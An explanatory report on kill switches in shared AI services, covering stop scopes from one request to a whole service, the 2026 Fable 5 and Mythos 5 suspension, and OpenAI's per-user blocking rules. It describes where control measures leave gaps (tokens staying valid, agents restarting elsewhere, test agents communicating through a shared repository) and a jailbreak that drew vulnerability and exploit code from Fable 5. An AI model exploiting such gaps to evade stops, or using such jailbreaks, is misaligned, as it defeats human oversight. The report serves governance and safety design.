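# Per-user and per-session kill switches in shared AI services

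## What is a kill switch in a shared AI service, and what can it stop?

A kill switch is a control, prepared in advance, that stops an AI system or part of its use without needing the system's cooperation. Most people reach large AI models over a network, on machines that serve many other customers at the same time. Whoever wants to stop something therefore has to choose the *scope* of the stop: one reply, one conversation, one person, one company's access, or the model for everybody. A per-user kill switch cuts off one person. A per-session kill switch ends one continuous conversation or one run of an agent. An agent is a language model that a program calls in a loop, with tools such as a web browser or a database to use between calls.

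The provider is the company that serves the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An operator is a business that builds a product on the provider's model and has its own end users. Engineers call this arrangement multi-tenant because many customer organisations, the tenants, share the same machines, software and model. Sharing keeps expensive chips busy, but it also means a stop can cut off users it wasn't aimed at, who are called bystanders.

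### The path of one request

Suppose a travel company sells a booking assistant built on a provider's model. A traveller logs in and asks for a hotel in Lisbon. The message goes first to the travel company's server, which adds the company's standing instructions and the conversation so far. The server then attaches the company's API key (a secret string that identifies a paying customer) and sends everything to the provider. The company can easily stop one person at this point because it knows who the traveller is. If it closes the account, the traveller's next message never reaches the provider.

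The provider's gateway comes next. It checks the key and can refuse the request, but every traveller's requests carry the same key, which identifies only the travel company. The provider can single out one traveller only if the company labels its requests by end user, for instance with what OpenAI calls a safety identifier. Intermediaries can pass this label along too, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains. The gateway software described in Fairvisor's *Kill Switches* also relies on labels. An administrator specifies a request field, such as a tenant's ID, and a value to block, and the gateway rejects every exact match before checking any other rule.

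After the gateway, a request enters shared machinery, which *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides into three layers. A router sends the request to one of many workers, each running the model on one or more chips. The worker's runtime keeps a queue, stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute a long conversation at every turn, and packs requests from different customers into one batch. The chips then process the batch together. The scheduler selects requests from the queue at each step of the computation (*LLMVisor*, 2026), so a provider could in principle leave one request out of the next step and continue processing the rest, whereas switching off the chips would stop them all.

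How many customers a shutdown affects depends partly on which service tier each one pays for. In the tiers that Lee and colleagues surveyed, a dedicated endpoint gives one customer exclusive use of its chips, while the standard tier runs on shared capacity. A provider can therefore power down a dedicated endpoint without interrupting service to other companies.

Then the model answers. If the answer is a tool call, such as an instruction to reserve a room, the travel company's program carries it out and sends the result back as a new request, which follows the same path. Lee and colleagues say an agent's task can take anything from a few such calls to hundreds, over seconds or hours. The provider's gateway can refuse the request on each pass. Some operators put a second gateway in front of the tools. PolicyLayer, a vendor of such gateways, checks an agent's permissions before every tool call,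 so once an administrator withdraws them, the next call fails.

The legal scholar Oren Perez has drawn the same map from the other end, asking where anyone could halt an agent that is already running. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, lists six sites and finds that a halt at any of them is partial:

- **The model's output.** The provider can stop new output, but the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has received.
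- **The interfaces to tools.** The operator can cut one tool off, and the program may retry or find another route.
- **The server that runs the agent's program.** The operator or its cloud company can shut this down. Someone can start the program again elsewhere.
- **The servers that run the model.** If the provider stops these from answering, the program keeps running, with tool calls already issued.
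- **The chips.** Chip makers and regulators have some influence here, though export controls govern who acquires chips and not what the chips do afterwards.
- **The power supply.** A utility or data centre can cut it, at the risk of corrupting the logs.

Nobody controls all six sites, and halting an agent at any of them does not undo messages it has sent or orders it has placed. Perez does not present the list as exhaustive and adds one more site, the channel between agents, from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents communicated through a shared repository of software components.

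### Scopes from one request to the whole service

Where a stop acts and how much it stops are separate choices. A gateway can refuse one request or all of them, whereas a power cut cannot single out one request. The table orders the scopes roughly from narrowest to widest.

| Scope | What stops | Who is a bystander | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One call to the model, or one tool call | Usually nobody | Operator or provider |
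| Session | One conversation or agent run, with its context and tools | Anyone else relying on that run; the user's other sessions continue | Operator, or a provider that hosts the session |
| User | All of one end user's sessions | Anyone sharing the account | Operator; provider, if requests carry a user label |
| Tenant | Everything one customer organisation runs on the service | All the organisation's well-behaved users | Provider, or the organisation itself |
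| Feature | One function, such as web browsing or fine-tuning | Everyone who used the function properly | Provider; operator, within its own product |
| Model | One model, for all tenants | All the model's users, unless another model will do | Provider; in some places a government |
| Service | All models and all tenants | Everyone | Provider; in some places a government |

The order is rough because the scopes do not always nest. Switching off web browsing for every customer affects more people than suspending one tenant, but each of them loses much less. A provider can also combine scopes, for example by removing one feature from one tenant.

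Suspending a whole tenant instead of one user can cut off many people who had no part in the problem. If an operator sends no user labels, its provider can't easily block one user alone, and OpenAI warns that for some of its models it may then suspend the whole organisation. Tenants can also cut off their own access. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a single toggle that rejects every tool call passing through an organisation's gateway, whether a person or an agent made it, and contrasts this with suspending one user through the company's login system.

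Government powers to stop AI mostly apply to whole models or services. Perez explains that under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Chinese regulators can order a generative AI service suspended. In Korea, the head of any central agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would give the government a narrower power to order a company to suspend an identified pattern of use.

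An order to cut off one group of users can also cut off everyone else if the provider cannot identify that group. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

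### Four acts under one word

A kill switch's scope determines whose work stops, but people use "stop" to mean at least four different acts: refusing new work, ending work already in progress, revoking credentials, and quarantining stored data.

Most bans block new work. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, when OpenAI blocks an end user for a serious violation, all future requests with that user's identifier return an error. Taken literally, this doesn't stop anything already under way. A reply still being generated, a password the agent holds for another company's system, and files left over from the session may each need a separate command.

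A kill switch that is checked only at login cannot stop an agent that logged in an hour ago. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that a control that can only refuse new requests is insufficient for something that acts in a loop. Its system therefore checks the kill switch at every authorisation, so that a stop takes effect on the agent's next action, without waiting for a credential to expire. This adds a check to every request, so the check has to be fast. The paper adds that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

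In Anthropic's hosted agent service, an interrupt stops work that has already started. By default it halts every active thread of a multi-agent session, but an interrupt that names a thread halts only that one, according to Anthropic's documentation. It can be hard to tell when the work has ended. Anthropic's *Session operations* cautions that a session can have the status "idle" while a workflow run is still open. Some work also cannot be stopped. PolicyLayer acknowledges that its switch cannot stop a tool call that the gateway has already forwarded.

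Revoking credentials limits an agent's ability to act on other systems. The identity company Okta sells a "kill switch" for AI agents that does only this. An administrator manually disables the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it, after which the agent can obtain no new tokens (the digital passes it shows to other systems). In the scheme that GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* documents, suspending an agent immediately blocks any new delegation of authority to it, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire, because the systems that accept them verify the token itself without checking with the issuer. The suggested remedy is to issue short-lived tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation from permanently removing an agent's identity, because an agent may keep its registration and trust relationships after its session is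 revoked, and so remain a dormant threat.

Quarantining stored data means setting aside what the session leaves behind (files, memory, logs, the conversation) so that nobody resumes from it or spreads it, but investigators can still read it. Deleting the data can destroy the evidence they need. In Anthropic's agent service, archiving a session makes it read-only and preserves its history, while deleting it destroys the record and the container the agent worked in. Files and memory stores are separate from the session and survive in both cases, so a later session could pick up whatever a compromised one wrote there.

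### The graded view, from 2023 to 2026

The case for preparing a range of stops, and not just one big one, goes back to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They borrowed the response process from cybersecurity and much of the list of controls from an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The list has five categories:

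1. User-based restrictions, such as blocking named people or groups, or serving only an approved list.
2. Limits on how often people can use the model, for instance a cap on prompts per hour.
3. Restrictions on capabilities or features, among them output filters and the removal of fine-tuning.
4. Restrictions on use cases, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on certain tools.
5. Shutdown, which runs from withdrawing a model from the market to cutting power and destroying the model.

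They wanted the first four tools mainly because the fifth, a shutdown, breaks the products that customers have built. A company will therefore put it off, and will hesitate longer the more its customers depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues argued that finer tools would make it easier for companies to act as a precaution. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company discovers that agents built on its model are running a destabilisation campaign, and it caps prompts per hour for all customers except pre-approved ones such as emergency services.

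They say the scheme works only for models whose developer, or another party upstream, controls access. Once people can download a model and run it themselves, the restrictions are "largely unenforceable". They also raise the labelling problem in a footnote. A provider can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but may find it hard to tell apart the users of those customers' products without identity checks and data-sharing. The list also has no entry for ending a single running session. Its "session resets" clear a model's context after a set number of prompts, to limit what the model can do.

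Three years later, most parts of an off-switch exist, but a complete one does not. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use, describes an off-switch made up of four procedures: slowing access, suspending a customer or workspace, retiring a model version with notice, and terminating the platform itself in a catastrophe. Ansari gives it the top rating, "currently deployable", but notes that four vendors (Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) have each only partially turned it into a product. The rating means only that the commercial groundwork is in production at a major provider, not that the mechanism is complete. It also assumes that the company deploying the model cooperates, and Ansari rates the off-switch inadequate against a highly capable adversary who can retrain the model.

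The entry's vendor evidence is also uneven. For Amazon and OpenAI, Ansari cites procedures for retiring products with advance notice, which are little use in an emergency. The entry describes an escalation from throttling to suspension to termination only for Anthropic. This probably understates OpenAI's controls, since OpenAI blocks individual end users. Elsewhere in the taxonomy, all four vendors have finer controls, which manage access or set quotas for units such as an organisation, a project or a single key. The narrowest unit in the off-switch entry is the customer or workspace, so the entry still doesn't cover individual sessions.

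MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects business systems, advertises that missing piece. By the company's own account, its Agent Kill Switch can halt a single request, a session, an individual agent or an entire tenant. MuleSoft's earlier announcement describes a soft stop that lets work in progress finish and a hard stop that cuts traffic at once. It also claims that a kill instantly revokes the agent's tokens and that a "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact previous state. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* repeated the four scopes in September 2026 and reported the company's further claim that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

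MuleSoft's setup instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe something narrower. One policy flags suspicious behaviour, a person reviews the flag, and a second policy then blocks that agent's identity at the model proxies, the gateways through which agents reach a model. The block's only scope is the agent, and the instructions include no step for stopping a single request, session or tenant, or for revoking tokens. "Quarantine" here means refusing the agent new calls to the model and does not affect stored data. The feature runs only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and the block applies only at proxies where an administrator has installed the policy, so an agent with another route to a model could keep using it.

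## Why stop one user or session rather than the whole service?

Most people on a shared service have nothing to do with a given problem. If one customer in 100,000 is using a model to write malware, closing that customer's account ends the misuse without affecting the other 99,999, whereas withdrawing the model would take it away from all of them. This is the simplest argument for narrow stops, and it is hard to refute in cases of ordinary misuse.

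How much other users lose when the whole service stops depends on what they use it for and what they could use instead. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Some abandoned tasks or put them off until the study ended. An English teacher took so much longer to gather materials that she had to adjust her schedule or work overtime. One student would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due. Participants also understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own. A sample of ten volunteers, picked because they relied on these tools, can't show how common these effects are. But unlike people caught in an emergency shutdown, the participants knew about the interruption in advance.

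*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the usual argument for an off-switch assumes people can interrupt a dangerous activity without creating a greater hazard. That assumption gets weaker as more essential services, such as hospitals, banks or utilities, come to depend on the same provider's model.

Stopping one user or session costs less than stopping the whole service, so an operator can do it earlier, on weaker evidence. O'Brien and colleagues noted that companies hesitate to shut down a model their customers need, and they may be right to. A stop is worthwhile when the chance of harm, multiplied by the harm the stop would prevent, exceeds the cost of the stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspicious agent run might do $100,000 of damage and that ending it would waste $100 of work. Ending the run is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.1%. If the only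 stop available were a shutdown costing $2 million, using it would not be worthwhile even if the damage were certain.

Acting on weak evidence means acting on many false alarms. On a service with a million sessions a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one session in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms daily. A provider can tolerate needlessly interrupting 100 sessions a day, but not shutting down the whole service that often.

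### What a narrow stop can miss

These arguments assume that the problem lies in the stopped user or session. It may instead lie in something every customer uses, such as the model's weights or the platform's software. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, exploits a fault of this kind. If it works for one user, it will probably work for others, so banning the person who found it doesn't prevent anyone else from using it. Stopping one user is then not enough, because the harm continues in sessions that nobody is watching.

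Stopping a single session can also delay the wider stop that the situation calls for. Once the offending session ends, the alerts stop, and a tired team may think the problem is contained. Having a less disruptive option also gives managers a respectable reason to put off a full shutdown. They can stop a second session, and then a third, and each time this will look more proportionate than shutting down the service. A company that could only stop the whole service would at least have to decide on the first day whether to do it.

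It is also hard to stop the right agent without knowing who is running it or why, as *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) shows. The paper tested "payloads", pieces of text that halt an AI agent when it reads a page containing them. The two least selective payloads stopped legitimate agents almost as thoroughly as malicious ones, cutting the legitimate agents' performance to 0.8% and 1.6%. The paper calls this "a denial-of-service, not a kill switch". AutoGuard, the most selective of the effective payloads, is meant to make the model conclude that its task is illegitimate, so an agent with a legitimate task might continue. Legitimate agents still lost about three-quarters of their normal performance.

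A provider can see the customer's key and perhaps a user label. A stable label is enough to cut off one account, and it need not reveal the person's name. But to cut off everyone of a certain age or citizenship, the provider must know the age or citizenship of every user, including those who would keep their access. Stopping a group this way requires more identification than stopping one account, and errors in the records can lead to mistaken bans.

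### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended on each user's nationality, which Anthropic did not know. Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday, June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

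Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials that Thursday, according to press reports gathered in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At 1:15 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to pull the models, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Accounts of the talks differ. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw and that he refused. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told the Times that the company was happy to discuss the concerns.

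At 5:21 p.m. the government notified Anthropic of new export controls. In a letter that the Times saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a special licence to distribute either model "to all destinations worldwide" or to share it with people who were not US citizens. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans at home could in theory have kept using both models, but that night's shutdown included them. Anthropic left its other models running. It also asked Amazon's cloud business, which resells the models, to revoke access to both for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported.

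In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic wrote that the "net effect" of the order was that the company had to disable both models for everyone "to ensure compliance". On June 30, it explained that the order had taken effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It did not claim in either post that sorting users by nationality was impossible in principle, or describe any attempt to keep the models on for Americans.

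Lawyers and journalists supplied further reasons, which are inferences and not Anthropic's account:

- **Missing records.** The law firm behind Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* argues that Anthropic does not collect nationality data, as part of a commitment to privacy, and that with such data it could have cut off far fewer people. The firm also asserts that there was no written order, although the Times had seen the letter, so its account needs some caution.
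- **Indirect users.** A nationality rule applies to more than people who log in to Anthropic's site. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that foreign employees of a customer may reach the model through internal tools, automated agents or any program that forwards their requests.
- **Staff.** Some of the people who built and maintain the models are foreign nationals, as Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, observes. He thinks that enforcing the distinction quickly would have been nearly impossible for so widely distributed a product.
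- **Convenience.** The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes selective enforcement on a multi-tenant service as impractical and a global shutoff as "the path of least resistance". That is a weaker claim than Froman's, and it leaves some room for choice.

These points suggest that a nationality field in Anthropic's customer database would have helped less than Chamberlain Hrdlicka supposes. It would have covered Anthropic's direct account holders but not the travellers in the earlier example, who reach the model through a travel company's key. Operators would have had to check their users' citizenship and pass the answer along, with only hours to arrange it.

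Checking citizenship is also hard. Anthropic was already preparing to ask some users for a government ID and a live selfie, through the company Persona, and some people guessed that these checks could bring Fable 5 back for Americans. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* explains that they probably could not, because driver's licences in most states don't record citizenship and foreigners on visas can get them. An Anthropic engineer said the checks were unrelated to the two models. The checks had alarmed users anyway, partly because researchers had found Persona comparing people's biometric data with government watchlists.

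It was also unclear exactly whom the order covered. The government never published it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. The Times reported that it covered permanent residents (green card holders), but the law professor Alan Rozenshtein treated them as exempt when discussing how a control on the model's weights would affect Anthropic's staff. A company facing criminal penalties would have had good reason to read the order broadly.

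### Did the scope fit the fault?

Export law explains why the order was based on nationality. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a jailbreak works equally well for an American. If the flaw was as dangerous as officials feared, it was a shared fault, and the total shutdown contained it better than the order itself would have. A much narrower stop would have been enough if the flaw was minor.

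The evidence on that question is mixed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) says that a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute had separately reported "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole range of harmful abilities. That gives some support to the official worry. However, Anthropic tested the Amazon technique against older and weaker models and found that every one could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can easily check the claim. The government has published no comparable evidence.

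Officials also had an argument for a broad stop that did not depend on the details of the jailbreak. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps a matter of weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). On this view, the broad stop gave defenders time, but it also took a tool away from other defenders.

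Anthropic had planned to accept occasional jailbreaks and stop the people who used them. It tried to make each jailbreak narrow or hard to find, and it monitored use so that it could quickly shut down any that succeeded. To do this it kept customers' data for 30 days, which it admitted carried "real costs" with those customers. So here too, stopping individual users required the provider to know more about them.

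Access was restored by organisation, a narrower unit than the order had used. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Nationality no longer mattered within a listed organisation. Anthropic could apply this rule easily because its accounts identify organisations.

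Fable 5's new safeguard acts on individual requests. Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Its users had been without it for 19 days, while some organisations on the list got Mythos 5 back sooner.

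That classifier did not exist on the afternoon of June 12, so some kind of temporary wider stop was defensible. But its absence does not explain why the stop had to cover all uses of both models when the reported problem concerned one kind of security task.

### What the bystanders lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The loss from suspending it seems to have been small, at least for programmers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua counted their pull requests (proposed code changes) and how many of these the projects accepted within a week.

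During the suspension, about three-quarters of the Fable users' pull requests named Opus 4.8 instead. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect may well be zero. The developers didn't slow down either, opening 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. When the model returned, only 27% of their pull requests named it.

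These figures probably understate how much harm a shutdown can do. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, authors merged 95% of the changes themselves, usually with no approval from anyone else, so the merge rate might not reflect a fall in quality. Three days is also too short to build much that depends on a model. Most importantly, the developers had a good substitute from the same company, on the same accounts, and stopping the whole service would have taken that away too.

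Security teams complained much more loudly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, warned that a blunt restriction can slow the repair of software flaws and push people into less transparent workarounds. An unnamed lawyer feared that AI companies would become less willing to let the government test their models. Nolan reported that a British MP said hospitals had been using Fable 5. These are all claims rather than measurements, and a hospital can't have come to depend very heavily on a model that was three days old. The worry about testing is perhaps the most serious, because a provider that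 expects a total shutdown in return for bad news has a reason to share less of it.

### A worked example

The choice of scope is a bet on whether a fault is shared, and simple numbers help to show how the bet works. **All the figures here are invented for illustration.** Suppose an agent has done something alarming in one session and the provider does not yet know why. Let p be the chance that the fault is shared. An uncontained shared fault costs $50 million an hour. The provider has three switches, and the expected loss for each, in millions of dollars per hour, is as follows:

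- **Stop the session.** This costs nothing and fully deals with a local fault, but it leaves a shared fault uncontained. The expected loss is 50p.
- **Stop one feature**, such as web browsing, for everybody. This costs $0.2 million and prevents 80% of the harm from a shared fault. The other 20% comes to $10 million, so the expected loss is 0.2 + 10p.
- **Stop the service.** This costs $2 million and prevents all the harm, so the loss is 2 whatever p is.

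| Chance that the fault is shared (p) | Session | Feature | Service | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.00 | Session |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.00 | Feature |
| 4% | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.00 | Feature |
| 10% | 5.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 | Feature |
| 18% | 9.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Feature or service |
| 30% | 15.00 | 3.20 | 2.00 | Service |

The session and feature stops cost the same when 50p = 0.2 + 10p, which gives p = 0.5%. The feature and service stops cost the same when 0.2 + 10p = 2, which gives p = 18%. So the provider should stop only the session when p is below 0.5%, the feature when p is between 0.5% and 18%, and the whole service when p is above 18%.

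Without a feature switch, the provider would have to choose between stopping only the session, with an expected loss of $50p million an hour, and shutting everything down, with a loss of $2 million an hour. The provider should shut everything down once p passes 4%. A feature switch lets it keep the service running over a wide range of values of p, and at 4% it cuts the expected loss from $2 million an hour to $0.6 million. These figures support building intermediate switches more than relying on the narrowest one, because a one-in-200 chance of a shared fault is enough to make stopping the session alone a mistake.

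That result depends heavily on the assumed harm. If an uncontained shared fault cost $5 million an hour instead of $50 million, stopping the session would be the best choice up to 5%, and stopping the service would never be the best choice. The model also fails in at least three ways.

**Irreversible harm.** The calculation treats an hour of harm and an hour of downtime as the same sort of loss, although customers can resume work after an outage and nobody can undo a database leak or a death. One response is to assign such harm a very high dollar value. At $5 billion an hour, the provider should stop the whole service as soon as p exceeds 0.18%. If no dollar value seems right, the provider still has reason to start with a broad stop and narrow it later, because it can reverse a stop. That reason is weaker if the shutdown itself could do permanent damage, for instance in a hospital.

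In the first minutes of an incident, p is mostly a guess. Because each expected loss is linear in p, the provider can use the average of its guesses. If 1% and 30% seem equally likely, the average is 15.5%, and stopping the feature is narrowly the best choice. If the 30% becomes 40%, the average rises to 20.5%, which favours stopping the service. The decision can therefore depend on the least reliable number in the calculation. But a provider that ignored p and compared only the worst-case losses of 50, 10.2 and 2 would shut down the service at every alarm, however weak the evidence.

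**Losses outside the service.** Suppose $40 million of the $50 million falls on people who are not customers, such as the owners of computers that a hijacked agent breaks into. A provider that counts only its own and its customers' losses would put the harm at $10 million. It would then stop only the session for p up to 2.5%, and would not stop the whole service until p reached 90%. A government can make the opposite mistake. Officials who expect blame for an attack, but not for customers' lost work, will see little downside to a shutdown at almost any p.

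## How do providers cut off a single user, and when does a whole organisation go with them?

In a chat app such as ChatGPT, each user logs in to the provider directly, so the provider can easily cut off one person. When operators send requests from their own products through the API, the provider has to rely on the operator's labels to tell users apart. OpenAI has a system for cutting off single users through its API, and its rules also set out when a whole organisation loses access.

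### From a slow answer to a ban

OpenAI can act against an organisation and against one of its end users at the same time. A classifier sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk level. If an organisation's requests are repeatedly classed as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to GPT-5.

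The first step against a single end user is a delay. Language models normally stream a reply, showing each piece as soon as it is ready. When OpenAI suspects a user, it may hold back the stream while it runs more checks. A reply that passes appears after a pause long enough that OpenAI suggests showing a loading spinner. If the reply fails, the request ends and the user sees none of it.

OpenAI can also issue a warning about one user. According to OpenAI's *Webhook Events*, it sends an automatic message to the operator's server when it issues a warning about a safety identifier, the operator's label for a user, and another when it deactivates one. The operator can then look up a short record of the case. OpenAI's *Safety* lists a reason among the record's fields, but OpenAI may leave it empty, so the operator may not learn why it lost a user. If the operator has hashed its labels, as OpenAI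 asks, OpenAI has no address for the user, and any explanation has to come from the operator.

The last step is to block the identifier, after which every request that uses it fails. OpenAI does this only when it has high confidence that a violation occurred. It is a little unclear which models the block covers. OpenAI describes a complete loss of access to its models but mentions the error only for GPT-5 requests, even though the sample code in the same guide calls a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI currently names only risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry as grounds for blocking an identifier.

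People with their own OpenAI accounts face a similar sequence of a warning, a temporary suspension and permanent closure. OpenAI emails an appeal link with each, but doesn't promise that a review will restore the account. Its guide to safety identifiers describes no appeal for someone who uses the model through an operator's product.

OpenAI has also slowed down whole accounts without suspending them. Around the release of GPT-5.6, it explained that a high volume of risky cybersecurity or biology requests could trigger extra checks on all of an account's requests to certain models, whatever the subject, until the activity died down. Users who wanted a faster response could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model without these checks. OpenAI's current article, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes checks on individual requests and no longer mentions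 account-wide ones, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses them. Slowing an account is a reasonable response to weak evidence, because a wrongly suspected user loses some time but keeps the service.

### Separate rules for cybersecurity

OpenAI has other rules for models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to grade dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, is rated Critical. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily suspend a customer's access to these models during a review if the customer's suspicious activity passes a threshold.

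If an operator sends a unique identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI mentions review and warnings only for single-user suspensions, so an operator that sends no identifiers can't count on either. Identifiers are officially optional, but leaving them out would be reckless for these models.

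OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for customers who arrange for it not to retain their data. A request that looks suspicious may return an error, sometimes partway through a reply. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but it is probably more important to catch these requests as they arrive when there are no stored prompts to search later for a pattern of behaviour. These customers can still lose access for one user, or for everyone, if enough suspicious activity builds up.

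A customer who thinks OpenAI has limited its access by mistake can ask support to restore it before "the 7-day period" ends. OpenAI does not define this period, but it appears to be the length of the suspension. Under the biology and chemistry rules, however, an organisation usually has seven days after a warning before it loses access. An operator that confused the two periods might expect a week's notice of a cybersecurity suspension and get none.

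OpenAI admits that it is still calibrating the cybersecurity checks and that they will sometimes flag legitimate research, so it makes sense for the resulting suspensions to be temporary.

### Can OpenAI lift a block?

OpenAI apparently cannot reverse a block on an individual identifier, at least for the blocks in its main guide. The June 2026 version said that OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", and OpenAI still says so. Its automatic messages are consistent with this. Operators can receive a notice that OpenAI has warned or deactivated an identifier, but OpenAI lists no message for reinstating one, and the case record allows only "warning" and "deactivation" notices.

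If OpenAI can temporarily suspend one user's identifier under its cybersecurity rules, it must have some way to restore its access. OpenAI does not say why it can't do the same after a biology or chemistry block.

An operator could get around a mistaken block by giving the customer a new identifier, which would restore service immediately. But OpenAI could not distinguish this from helping a banned user return, which it tells operators to prevent, so the operator would risk losing its own access.

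A provider that can't undo a block should also wait for stronger evidence before imposing one. This is presumably why OpenAI requires high confidence before it blocks a user, and uses delays and warnings until then.

### The operator writes the label

All of this depends on an identifier that the operator supplies and OpenAI cannot check. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks operators for a string that uniquely identifies each user, and recommends making it by hashing a username or email address. A hash function always turns the same input into the same scrambled string, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without seeing the username or address.

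An example shows how much the choice of label matters. Suppose an operator has 10,000 users, and one of them sends a single forbidden request in each of 30 sessions. The provider blocks an identifier after five flagged requests and suspends an organisation after 20. These figures are invented; OpenAI's guide gives no numbers for its thresholds.

| What the operator sends | What the provider does | Bystanders cut off |
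|---|---|---|
| No identifier | Suspends the organisation after 20 flagged requests | 9,999 |
| One identifier shared by all users | Blocks that identifier after 5 | 9,999 |
| A new identifier for each session | Never blocks an identifier, because none reaches 5; suspends the organisation after 20 | 9,999 |
| A stable hashed identifier for each user | Blocks the misuser after 5 | 0 |

Sending the same identifier for multiple users is worse than sending none, because the provider thinks it is cutting off one person and so acts sooner. Under OpenAI's rules, it also can't lift the block afterwards. The operator could change the shared identifier, but this would look like evasion.

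If an operator assigns a new identifier to each session, one user who misuses the service in 20 sessions looks like 20 people who each misbehaved once. Blocking any of those identifiers would achieve nothing, since the user has already moved on to the next. The operator also appears to have an unusually large number of abusive customers. OpenAI recommends session IDs for people who try a product without logging in, so an operator with a free preview can't entirely avoid this weakness.

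A stable identifier lets a block follow the user into the next session, but the operator has to send it every time. OpenAI doesn't carry identifiers over between sessions or between its APIs, so a company that labels only its text requests leaves its live voice traffic unlabelled. The block also doesn't stop a banned user who registers again as someone else.

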